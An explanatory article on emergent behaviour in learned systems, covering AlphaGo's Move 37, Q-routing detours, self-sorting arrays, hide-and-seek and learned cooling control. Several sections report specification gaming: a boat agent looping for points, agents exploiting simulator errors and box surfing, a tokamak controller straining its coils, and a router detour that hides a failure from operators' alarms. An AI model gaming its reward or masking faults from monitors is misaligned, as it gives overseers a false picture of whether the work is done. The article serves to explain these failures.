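# Emergent optimisation beyond the specified objective: how learned systems find unplanned strategies and work around bottlenecks

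## Objectives, metrics and strategies nobody wrote

In machine learning, engineers choose a score and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a program to raise it, instead of spelling out what the program should do. The finished program often achieves its score through a strategy that nobody on the team wrote down or had in mind. Sometimes the strategy is better than any the team knew, but it may also be useless or harmful and still score just as well. Researchers call such behaviour emergent. It occurs in board games, in the control of fusion reactors and in language models that write and run code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of it, most of them first-hand.

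Discussions of these cases go wrong quickly if "the goal" is allowed to mean several things at once, so the terms come first.

### Three things people call the goal

The *specified objective* is the reward, loss or score that training optimises. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, including the conditions nobody thought to write down. The *designer's metric* is the number people use to judge whether the system works.

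A household robot shows how the intended goal, the reward and the metric can differ. Dharna and colleagues imagine an owner who wants a clean house with everything in its place, and a robot whose reward rises as visible clutter falls. The robot can earn that reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. To extend their example, the manufacturer might also judge the robot by how many minutes it takes per room. A robot that shoves toys under the sofa then gets full reward and a good time, but doesn't do what the owner wants. One that slowly puts every toy on the right shelf gets full reward and satisfies the owner, but has a poor time. One that rushes through and leaves half the mess does well only on time.

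Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew part of this distinction under other names. According to Analytics India Magazine, they separated the "ideal specification", meaning the designers' wishes, from the "design specification", and illustrated the difference with King Midas. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but he hadn't mentioned that he would still need to eat, presumably because it hadn't occurred to him that he had to.

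Designers often use the specified objective as their metric because it is already available. Any flaw in the objective is then also a flaw in the metric that should reveal it.

### How a score selects behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, observes its situation and chooses an action using a policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The action changes the situation, and sooner or later the agent receives a reward. Training then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This cycle often repeats millions of times.

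*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. The first stage used no reinforcement learning. A neural network learned to predict human experts' moves from a set of 30 million positions, taken from games on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen before, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time. The team recognised that predicting experts' moves is a different objective from beating them, and described the next stage as adjusting the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games".

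In that next stage the network played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero for every move until the game ended, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After the game, training changed the network's weights, written ρ, according to

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network plays move $a_t$ in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ is the final result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The derivative gives the direction in which to shift the weights to make the move just played more probable. Multiplying it by $z_t$ keeps that direction after a win and reverses it after a loss. The rule includes no Go concepts such as good shape or territory. It is also crude, because a blunder in a game that the network went on to win is reinforced as much as the winning move. The updates average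 out in favour of moves that tend to win only over a great many games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained to imitate experts.

Evolutionary search gets similar results without calculus. It starts with candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them and repeats. In FunSearch, a DeepMind system that Dharna and colleagues describe, a language model writes and alters short programs while an automatic evaluator scores the results. FunSearch led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, said that their language models had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and he attributed the creativity to "hill climbing in the code space".

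In both methods, the designers write the test, and the search keeps whatever strategies score well on it. An ugly, risky or irrelevant strategy is penalised only if the score measures that flaw. Both methods can also select only among behaviours that occurred during the search, so the result depends a good deal on chance.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who led the work on the program, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Some people watching thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake, and Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that others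 suspected a glitch. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

How does a program that started out imitating humans come to play a move that humans almost never play? In the design that Silver and colleagues had published that January, AlphaGo did not simply play its network's favourite move. It ran simulations of how the game might continue, and at each point in a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

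$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. $P$ is the probability that the expert-imitating network gives the move, and $N$ is the number of times the simulations have tried it. A move that experts rarely play starts with a very small bonus, but if the positions it leads to keep evaluating well, its $Q$ can outweigh the bonus of more conventional moves. The evaluations came from fast play-outs to the end of the game and from a second network, the value network, which had learned to predict the winner from 30 million self-play positions. When the simulations finished, AlphaGo played the move they had visited most.

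Bailey argues from this design, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, that the value of the move must have come from self-play, since the human games could hardly have supplied it. Bailey also concludes that a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have found the move, because its self-play might never have reached positions of that kind.

Accounts differ on how much the move mattered. Looking back ten years later in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), called it decisive. He says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, which he calls "a display of incredible foresight". *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), an analysis from the week of the match, treats the move as a psychological blow that did not win the game. Expert commentators had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and he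 seemed to stumble late in the game, when he had only a minute for each move. Both accounts are consistent with the more modest claim that the move was sound, that it broke with convention, and that professionals have since absorbed it. Silver says that it is "part of Go knowledge now".

### The boat in the lagoon

That December, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a very different result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most players think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress round the course. OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the game's score, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced.

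The agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it steered in a large circle and timed its movements to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Although it did not finish the race, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

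The boat circled because three targets kept reappearing, so it could score from them for as long as the game lasted, whereas a boat that follows the course leaves each target behind. Google DeepMind (2020) analysed the points as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a number to every situation, such as the boat's distance round the course, and rewards only the change in that number from one step to the next. A boat that circles back to its starting point then loses as much reward as it gained (leaving aside any discount on later rewards), so circling gives no net reward. Dharna and colleagues add that the layout of the course contributed as well as the scoring rule. With no lagoon, or with the targets placed a little differently,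 the same rule would probably not have taught the boat to circle.

OpenAI had also put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for racing agents, so the specified objective and the designer's metric were the same number. Anyone who read only the benchmark results would have concluded that the agent raced better than people, because the problem was visible only in the boat's behaviour.

AlphaGo started from human games and used a search procedure to play, while OpenAI describes its boat-racing agent simply as a reinforcement learner. But the same kind of process shaped both programs, making behaviour that raised the score more common. Dharna and colleagues make the general claim that one optimisation process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits. The difference lay in the scores. The rules of Go define winning, and nobody in Seoul wanted AlphaGo to do anything beyond winning, so whatever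 raised its score was welcome. In CoastRunners, raising the score matched what the researchers wanted for most of the course, but not in the lagoon. The strangeness of the behaviour didn't show whether it was a breakthrough or an exploit, since experts who saw Move 37 suspected an error in what turned out to be good play.

### What "emergent" means here

From here on, emergent behaviour means behaviour that the designers neither wrote nor expected. Dharna and colleagues use nearly the same wording, "not explicitly programmed or anticipated". The definition depends partly on what the designers expected, and expectations change. A fifth-line shoulder hit would surprise far fewer professionals today than it did in 2016.

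Some writers on language models reserve the word "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Here it also covers abilities that develop gradually. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games, trained for 40 days. Silver describes how it gradually arrived at the corner patterns that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own, which were new to everyone. He calls the process an accumulation of "micro discoveries".

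Foresight has to be considered separately in the training rule and in the trained system. The training rule has none, because it adjusts earlier moves only after the result is known. AlphaGo did look ahead during play, but its engineers had built the look-ahead search by hand. If Move 37 counts as foresight, the engineers planned the capacity for it, and only this particular use was a surprise. The boat's timing could reflect anticipation or only a reaction to whatever was on the screen just before a target reappeared. These would look the same from outside, and OpenAI reported no test to distinguish them.

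Hassabis's comments during the match show how words that suggest intent can be shorthand for a number. In the fourth game, AlphaGo went wrong after a brilliant move by Lee, and Hassabis tweeted that the program had thought it was doing well at move 79 and had realised its error only at move 87. He then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87 (WGBH, *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that when a system pursues a task over several steps, people use words like desire or ambition, which can hide the question of what caused the behaviour. It also states that a system without malice can still do great harm.

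### Three different things called drift

When a system does something other than what its designers wanted, people often say its objective has "drifted". The term covers at least three situations that need different fixes.

The boat's objective was wrong from the start and did not drift, and training steadily raised the agent's score on it. Only OpenAI's understanding of its scoring rule changed. A simple check for this problem is to score both the odd behaviour and the wanted behaviour on the specified objective. If the odd behaviour scores higher, the objective is at fault, and more training will make the problem worse.

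A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good objective. Suppose the household robot is again rewarded for every mug it puts in the sink, and the sink is under the window in every training kitchen. A policy that heads for sinks and a policy that heads for windows earn identical rewards, so training does not favour either. In a kitchen with the sink on the opposite wall, the robot may carry the mug smoothly to the window and set it down on the floor. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that coincided with the right one only during training. Here the robot earns no reward for its mistake, so the objective would have exposed the error if training had included such a kitchen. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise list poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation as separate sources of danger.

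From here on, "objective drift" refers only to the remaining situation, the one in which what the system's behaviour is directed at changes over training or over a long run. Suppose the robot sets out to tidy the house, meets a jammed cupboard door and starts to free it. By mid-afternoon it is taking the cupboard apart while the toys still lie on the carpet. Detecting this requires comparing the early part of the run with the late part, because neither the scoring rule nor a test in a new kitchen would reveal it. Even then, a change of activity is weak evidence of a change of aim, because the toys may belong in that cupboard and the robot may still be trying to put them away.

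## How local routing rules steer around congestion

Some systems work around an obstacle with a rule short enough to check by hand. The clearest case is computer networks, which carry data in small units called packets. Each packet hops from one machine, or node, to the next until it reaches its destination. When packets arrive at a node faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue. The simplest kind of router calculates in advance the path with the fewest hops and keeps using it however long the queues grow.

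### Q-routing, step by step

*A Distributed Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Network Routing* (Littman and Boyan, 1993) puts a small reinforcement learner in every node. Boyan and Littman call this method Q-routing in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*. It needs no central controller and no advance knowledge of the network's layout.

Each node $x$ keeps a table of estimates. The entry $Q_x(d,y)$ is the time $x$ expects a packet to need to reach destination $d$ if $x$ hands it to the neighbouring node $y$. To send a packet, $x$ picks the neighbour with the lowest entry. As soon as $y$ has the packet, it sends back its own lowest estimate for the rest of the journey:

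$$t = \min_z Q_y(d,z)$$

By then $x$ also knows how long the packet waited in its own queue, $q$, and how long it took to cross the link, $s$. It adjusts its entry by

$$\Delta Q_x(d,y) = \eta\,\bigl(q + s + t - Q_x(d,y)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Boyan and Littman usually set it to 0.5, which moves it halfway.

Suppose $x$'s entry for $y$ is 10. A packet waits 4 units in the queue and takes 1 to cross, and $y$ replies that it estimates 9 more units to the destination. The new total is 14, so the entry rises to 12. If another neighbour has an entry of 11, the next packet goes there. At that point the first packet is still about 9 units from its destination, so its delay can't yet be measured there.

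Boyan and Littman tested Q-routing in simulation, mostly on an irregular grid of 36 nodes. Under light traffic, it performed poorly at first, then about as well as shortest-path routing, which is the best possible policy when there are no queues. Under heavy traffic, shortest-path routing overloaded the network. Of the 1,260 routes between pairs of nodes, 570 ran through one node in the centre and 573 through another, and both jammed. Q-routing sent some of the traffic on a longer route across the top of the grid and kept delivering efficiently. It also jammed eventually, but only at a considerably higher load. When the researchers cut links during a run, or switched the traffic from vertical to horizontal, Q-routing adapted quickly.

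The detour across the top is emergent only in a weak sense. Boyan and Littman designed the rule to balance short paths against congestion, and they expected detours of some kind. Nobody specified this particular detour, which was determined by the traffic.

### A detour that the alarm misses

A simplified example shows why such a router can act before its operators notice anything. Packets can go by route B, which takes 2 units of time, or route C, which takes 3. C can carry all the traffic without slowing down. The router has accurate estimates of both, so it sends every packet by B. The operators watch the mean delivery time of the last 100 packets, and an alarm goes off if it passes 3.5.

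The delivery time through B then rises to 6. The first slow packet raises B's estimate from 2 to 4, halfway to 6. This is more than C's estimate of 3, so the next packet and every later one go through C.

| Packets since B slowed | Mean of last 100, with rerouting | Mean of last 100, without rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 38 | 2.41 | 3.52 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 6.00 |
| 101 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

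Without rerouting, every slow packet adds 0.04 to the mean, and the alarm goes off at the 38th. With rerouting, the mean peaks at 3.03 and settles at 3, so the alarm never goes off.

The router moved traffic away from B before the mean on the operators' dashboard had changed much, because the newest packet counts for half of the router's estimate but only a hundredth of the operators' mean. Both had the same evidence. The router reacted to the delay rather than predicting it, so the first slow packet still took the full 6 units. An alarm set at 3.5 on the router's estimate for B would have gone off after that one packet.

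The specified objective and the designer's metric are both delivery times, so they agree about as closely as they can, but the fault still does not show up in the metric. Operators of cloud systems have the same problem when components fail and their monitors do not show it. The network has also lost its spare route. If C later slows to 6 as well, the mean rises by 0.03 with each packet and passes 3.5 after 17 packets. The engineers will then probably check C first, because it was carrying the traffic, and may find only later that B failed long before.

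### Detours that outlast the jam

Now suppose somebody repairs B, and it takes 2 units again. The router's estimate for B is still 4. Only a packet sent via B could correct that estimate, but the router sends every packet via C because its estimate for C is 3, so every packet keeps taking 3 units when it could take 2.

In Boyan and Littman's simulations, Q-routing quickly found ways around new bottlenecks when traffic rose. It adapted much more slowly when traffic fell again, and never returned to the shortest paths. Choi and Yeung, in *Predictive Q-Routing*, call this the hysteresis problem and show it on a network of 15 nodes with three senders and one receiver. All three senders started on the shortest path and jammed one of its nodes. Two of them moved to a middle path and jammed that too. They then moved to a longer path with faster machines, and stayed there. In another run, one sender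 later stopped sending and the shortest path became available again, but Q-routing did not change its routes.

Boyan and Littman advise against sending occasional packets by random routes to refresh the estimates, because packets on bad routes lengthen the queues for those behind them. They tried having each node query all its neighbours for their current estimates before every decision, over a separate channel that added no traffic. This "full echo" version matched the shortest-path router exactly under light load, but did worse than plain Q-routing under heavy load. The routers kept switching most of the cross-network traffic between the top of the grid and the centre, jamming each in turn. Plain Q-routing's stale estimates prevent this switching, though they also keep detours in use after a jam has cleared.

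Choi and Yeung offer a compromise. Their router also records the best estimate it has ever had for each route, $B$, and a recovery rate, $R$, which is zero or negative and measures how quickly the route has tended to clear in the past. When it last updated a route $\Delta t$ ago, it compares routes by

$$Q' = \max(Q + \Delta t \cdot R,\; B)$$

The estimate for an unused route therefore falls gradually, but never below its lowest past value. Suppose B's recovery rate in the example is −0.1 per unit of time. Its estimate of 4 drops below C's 3 after a little more than 10 units, and the router sends one packet through B to check. If B is still slow, the estimate goes back up and the recovery rate shrinks by a tenth, so the next check comes later. In Choi and Yeung's tests, this version beat plain Q-routing under light and changing loads, and the two performed about equally under heavy load.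 The router does make a forecast of a sort, using a formula its designers wrote.

### When everyone's sensible detour slows everyone

Even a router with perfect information can make congestion worse. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess noticed that adding a road to a network can lengthen every journey on it.

In one example, 4,000 drivers are travelling from one town to another. The northern route starts with a narrow road, where the travel time in minutes is the number of cars on it divided by 100, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

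The council then opens a shortcut between the halfway points that takes no time to drive. A driver can now use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. The first to try it gets there in 40 minutes. Others follow, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road always takes 45. Once everyone has switched, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the whole journey takes 80. An old route would now take 85, so no driver can save time by switching back alone. Everyone's journey is 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened.

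Q-routing can fail in the same way. Its update includes the time a packet waits, but not the delay it causes other packets. On a network with these delays, nodes with accurate estimates would also send everything through the shortcut. The mean would rise here, so an alarm on it might well go off. But engineers checking the routers one by one would find each choosing its fastest route, and the heavy traffic on the shortcut would look like a success.

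Data-centre operators who replace switches a few at a time worry that the old and new ones may spread traffic by conflicting rules. *Ofan* (2026) tested such a mixture using a new load-balancing method for AI training, which was designed by engineers rather than learned by a system. Installing the method in only some of the switches still shortened the average completion time.

### Learned routers in data centres

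Services built on large language models now face a version of Boyan and Littman's problem. They run copies of a model on many machines, and a router must pick a machine for each request. Traditional routers rotate through the machines or choose the one with the fewest requests. *Calibrate, Then Route* (2026) points out that a one-line chat message and a thousand-token piece of reasoning each count as one request, though one can occupy a machine about a hundred times as long as the other. A machine with only one request may therefore be a poor choice. The paper's router scores each machine by how long the new request would take to finish there, which is close to what a Q-routing table stores.

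*Lodestar* (2026) describes a router that learns to predict response times while in service. It also describes a feedback loop that makes this difficult: the routing policy changes how busy the machines are, which changes the response times the router learns from, which changes the policy. Boyan and Littman had encountered the same loop, and wrote that the extra congestion from exploring changes the problem the nodes are solving.

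At least one learned router has reached production. llm-d, a project for serving language models across many machines, worked with Google on a router that trains its prediction model continuously. The model's inputs include prompt length, queue length and how much of the prompt the machine already has in its cache. According to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026), the project reports a 43% cut in median response time on a benchmark, and cuts of up to 40% in the waits for the first and later tokens on production clusters of Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI service. The same work lists safe exploration as an open question, so the difficulty that kept Q-routing on its old detours remains unsolved.

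Learned methods have a poorer record in a related problem, the automatic control of services in data centres, which includes deciding how many copies of a service to run. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) concludes that after a decade of research, learned controllers have "not reached production with a noticeable impact". Measurements in production systems are noisy and late, whereas a Q-routing node gets feedback from its neighbour after a single hop. The study also found that one learned controller's large advantage under late measurements came mostly from a weak baseline. Q-routing's baseline was weak too, since a fixed table of shortest paths ignores queues and almost any method that accounted for them could beat it under heavy load.

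### Arrays that sort themselves around dead cells

Q-routing measures the delay it works around, but *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) reports something like a detour in a system that makes no such measurement. The paper uses a row of numbers as a very simple model of how the cells of an embryo get organs into the right order.

Here each number in the list, called a cell, runs its own copy of a sorting rule, whereas normally one program sorts the whole list. Under the bubble rule, a cell compares itself with each neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order. Under the insertion rule, a cell can swap only to the left, and only once the cells on that side are in order. Under the selection rule, each cell has a target position, which starts at the far left. If the cell at that position is larger, the two swap directly.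 If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

The researchers then froze some of the cells so that they never start a swap. Neighbours can still shift the movable frozen cells, but not the immovable ones. The rules contain no reference to frozen cells and no check on whether a swap has helped.

To look for detours, Zhang and colleagues tracked "sortedness", the percentage of cells larger than the cell to their left (the first cell always counts). They looked for moments when it fell and then rose again, and scored these as "delayed gratification":

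$$D = \frac{\Delta S_{\text{increasing}} - \Delta S_{\text{decreasing}}}{\Delta S_{\text{decreasing}}}$$

If sortedness falls by 10 points and then climbs by 12.4, $D$ is 0.24. The bubble rule averaged 0.24 with no frozen cells, and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. The insertion rule's average rose from 1.1 to 1.19 over the same range, and the selection rule showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bubble and insertion rules backtrack in response to obstacles. They argue that a random walk, which would also move backwards sometimes, would not do so more often when more cells were frozen.

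The measure itself gives a reason for doubt, because it can register delayed gratification in a row with no obstacle and no detour. In the row 2 4 1 3, with nothing frozen, three of the four cells count as sorted, which is 75%. The bubble rule swaps the 4 and the 1, which are in the wrong order, and the row becomes 2 1 4 3. Sortedness drops to 50%. Two more correct swaps give 1 2 4 3 and then 1 2 3 4, raising sortedness to 75% and then 100%. The delayed gratification for this sequence is 1.

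Another way to measure progress is to count the pairs, anywhere in the row, that are in the wrong order. The example starts with three such pairs and goes to two, one and none. Every swap under the bubble or insertion rule removes exactly one, with or without frozen cells, so neither rule ever loses progress by this measure. The rise in $D$ need not be a response by the cells. Freezing a cell changes which swaps are possible and the order in which they happen, and that alone could change how often sortedness dips. The rise also appeared when Zhang and colleagues ran the ordinary versions of the two algorithms, in which one program does all the sorting.

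The error counts show more directly which rules get past an obstacle. A bubble cell can swap only with its neighbours, so it cannot pass an immovable cell. The cells on each side sort themselves separately, which should leave about two breaks in the order, one on each side of the immovable cell. The average error counts with one, two and three immovable cells were 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. Selection cells can jump over an immovable cell, so all the others should end up in order, with one break where the immovable cell sits in the wrong place. Their averages were 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91. So $D$ rises for the two rules whose cells cannot pass an immovable cell, and shows no clear trend for the one whose cells can.

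Zhang and colleagues give an example of the selection rule producing a detour. A cell holding a 3 cannot take the third position because a frozen cell is there, so it takes the fourth. But the rule already moves a cell's target one place to the right when a smaller cell blocks it, and a frozen cell presumably triggers the same step. The designers wrote that step for ordinary sorting, and it happens to work for frozen cells too.

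The written rules are enough to produce all of this, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge: "There is no magic here." They argue that people can know every rule of a system and still fail to predict what it will do. Their best evidence comes from how cells cluster, rather than how they handle obstacles. When cells following different rules were mixed in one row, those with the same rule gathered together during sorting, even though no cell could tell which rule another was following. In the mixture of bubble and selection cells, the share of cells next to one of their own kind started at 0.5 and peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where all the cells actually followed the same rule.

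The researchers suspected that the clusters formed because the kinds of cell sort at different speeds. A row of selection cells needs about 1,100 swaps to sort itself and a row of bubble cells about 2,450, so the selection cells in a mixed row would reach their places first and end up together. To test this, they used rows with many repeated numbers, where cells of one kind could stay together without spoiling the order. The clusters lasted to the end when selection cells were mixed with either slower kind, but not when bubble cells were mixed with insertion cells, which are about equally slow.

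## How trial-and-error search reaches strategies its designers did not expect

Boyan and Littman wrote the rule that their routers follow, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for their sorting cells. In reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, people specify only how to score the results, and repeated rounds of variation, scoring and selection produce the rule. Even a poor variant can survive a round if it scores slightly better than its rivals, so the search can reach a complicated strategy through a long series of small and partly accidental gains.

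### Where the surprises come from

Search can find unexpected strategies partly because there are so many possible behaviours. Until 2021, the Alphabet company Loon provided internet access from stratospheric balloons that could steer only by rising or descending into a different wind. Each choice between up and down doubles the number of possible flights, so thirty choices in a row allow more than a billion. Engineers can think through very few of these, and those few probably don't include the best one.

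Designers also leave constraints unstated because they seem too obvious to write down. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it did so using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The reward did not account for wear on the reactor, so training did not discourage this. The physicists asked the team not to do it again because they feared something would break. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

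Trial-and-error search can also use things outside the system being designed if the objective doesn't rule them out. Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz wave. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell hadn't specified that the circuit must generate the wave itself, and this one had become a radio receiver. Its wiring acted as an antenna for signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds that the test sampled.

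Most searches run in simulators, which add their own errors. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In some runs, the player moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. It also found movements that made fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements don't have the same effects in the real game, so the player had learned to exploit errors in the imitation.

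In all these examples the task stays the same during the search. When the opponent is also learning, the task keeps changing, because each side has to find a way to beat the other's new winning strategies.

### Hide-and-seek, phase by phase

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which produced an unusually long series of changes in strategy. Two teams of one to three agents played in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

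Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the specified objective was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, so agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

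At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders started pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

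Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The researchers call this box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building anything.

Box surfing, the fifth phase, works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not standing on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it carries the box along. Baker and colleagues list this among the "small inaccuracies" that their agents were very good at exploiting. The sixth phase was a sensible defence against this exploit.

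Dharna and colleagues report that the arena originally had no boundary, and the hiders won every game by grabbing a wall and running away backwards behind it forever. The team added outer walls and the penalty for leaving. Later, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, where no seeker could use it.

In a variant of the game, the researchers scattered 50 food pellets around the middle of an arena, rewarded the seekers for collecting them and gave the hiders the opposite reward. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The game already penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation time. When the researchers extended this penalty to the whole game, the hiders needed twice as much training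 but still learned to push the seekers away, now by staying near the centre and using a long box.

### What reward missed and object movement showed

Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game, meaning that one team's gain is the other's loss. If both teams improve equally, their rewards stay the same, as if neither had learned anything. A team's reward can even keep falling after it learns a new skill, as the hiders' did after they discovered the defence against box surfing. Baker and colleagues think this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

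The researchers therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, and how many the agents had locked, during the preparation time and over the whole game. When the hiders learned to build shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation time. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. The hiders again locked more boxes in advance when they learned to stop the seekers from surfing.

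These statistics separated the phases better than reward did, but they have limits. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly, and someone who had not watched the games could easily have missed the change. Baker and colleagues add that total distance moved does not show direction, and that good statistics will become harder to design as environments grow. Someone also has to think of counting locked boxes, which is much easier after seeing a hider lock one.

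The number of phases that emerged in the experiment seemed to depend on the game environment and the scale of training. With random rooms and walls, all six phases appeared, even with one member per team. Without walls, the most varied version of the game produced four phases, and three less varied versions produced only two. In two of those three, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields. Training with the standard batch size of 64,000 took 34 hours to reach the fourth phase, while runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged.

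The hiders could have learned to build a shelter before the seekers can move without predicting what the seekers will do, because training gives earlier actions credit for later reward. Baker and colleagues write that the hiders "intentionally" change their surroundings, and building the shelter early does look like foresight, but it may not show how much the agents understood about tools.

The researchers also retrained the agents on five other tasks to see whether hide-and-seek had taught them anything general. The hide-and-seek training helped slightly on three of them. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first phase, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later phases. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents did learn the skills, but that the network stores them in an entangled form that is hard to reuse. The results are equally consistent with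 the agents having learned routines specific to hide-and-seek.

### Cooling buildings with the constraints written down

A search on physical equipment has fewer chances to experiment, and its mistakes have worse consequences. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building.

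Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. That reward alone would be highest with the cooling switched off, so the designers added limits on the settings and 24 further constraints on what the plant's sensors should read afterwards.

At each step, the controller sampled 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the first set of limits. A group of neural networks predicted the effects of each combination $a$, and the disagreement between the networks served as a measure of uncertainty. The controller kept only the combinations for which

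$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the predicted sensor reading, $\sigma_c$ the uncertainty, $u$ the limit and $\alpha$ a number that sets the degree of caution. Suppose water must stay at or below 8 °C and $\alpha$ is 1. A combination with a prediction of 7.5 °C and an uncertainty of 0.4 passes, since the sum is 7.9. One with a prediction of 7.2 °C and an uncertainty of 1 fails, even though its predicted temperature is lower. From the combinations that remained, the controller usually chose the one with the highest value of

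$$-\mu_E(a) - \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

where $\mu_E$ is the predicted energy use and $\sigma_E$ its uncertainty. Some of the time it explored instead. The sign of the uncertainty term then changed, so combinations with less certain effects became more likely. The networks retrained every day on the new data. If no available action was safe, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the building's existing controller took over.

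To account for the weather, the researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's usual one. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the commercial building. These are solid results for two sites, although filters like these allow far fewer unexpected strategies than hide-and-seek did.

DeepMind (2018) quotes Dan Fuenffinger, an operator at one of Google's data centres, who was amazed to see the AI system controlling the cooling use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Chillers work harder when the air outside is warm, so cold weather probably offered savings that fixed rules had missed. DeepMind also reports that the system's improvement in energy efficiency over the period before AI control grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months.

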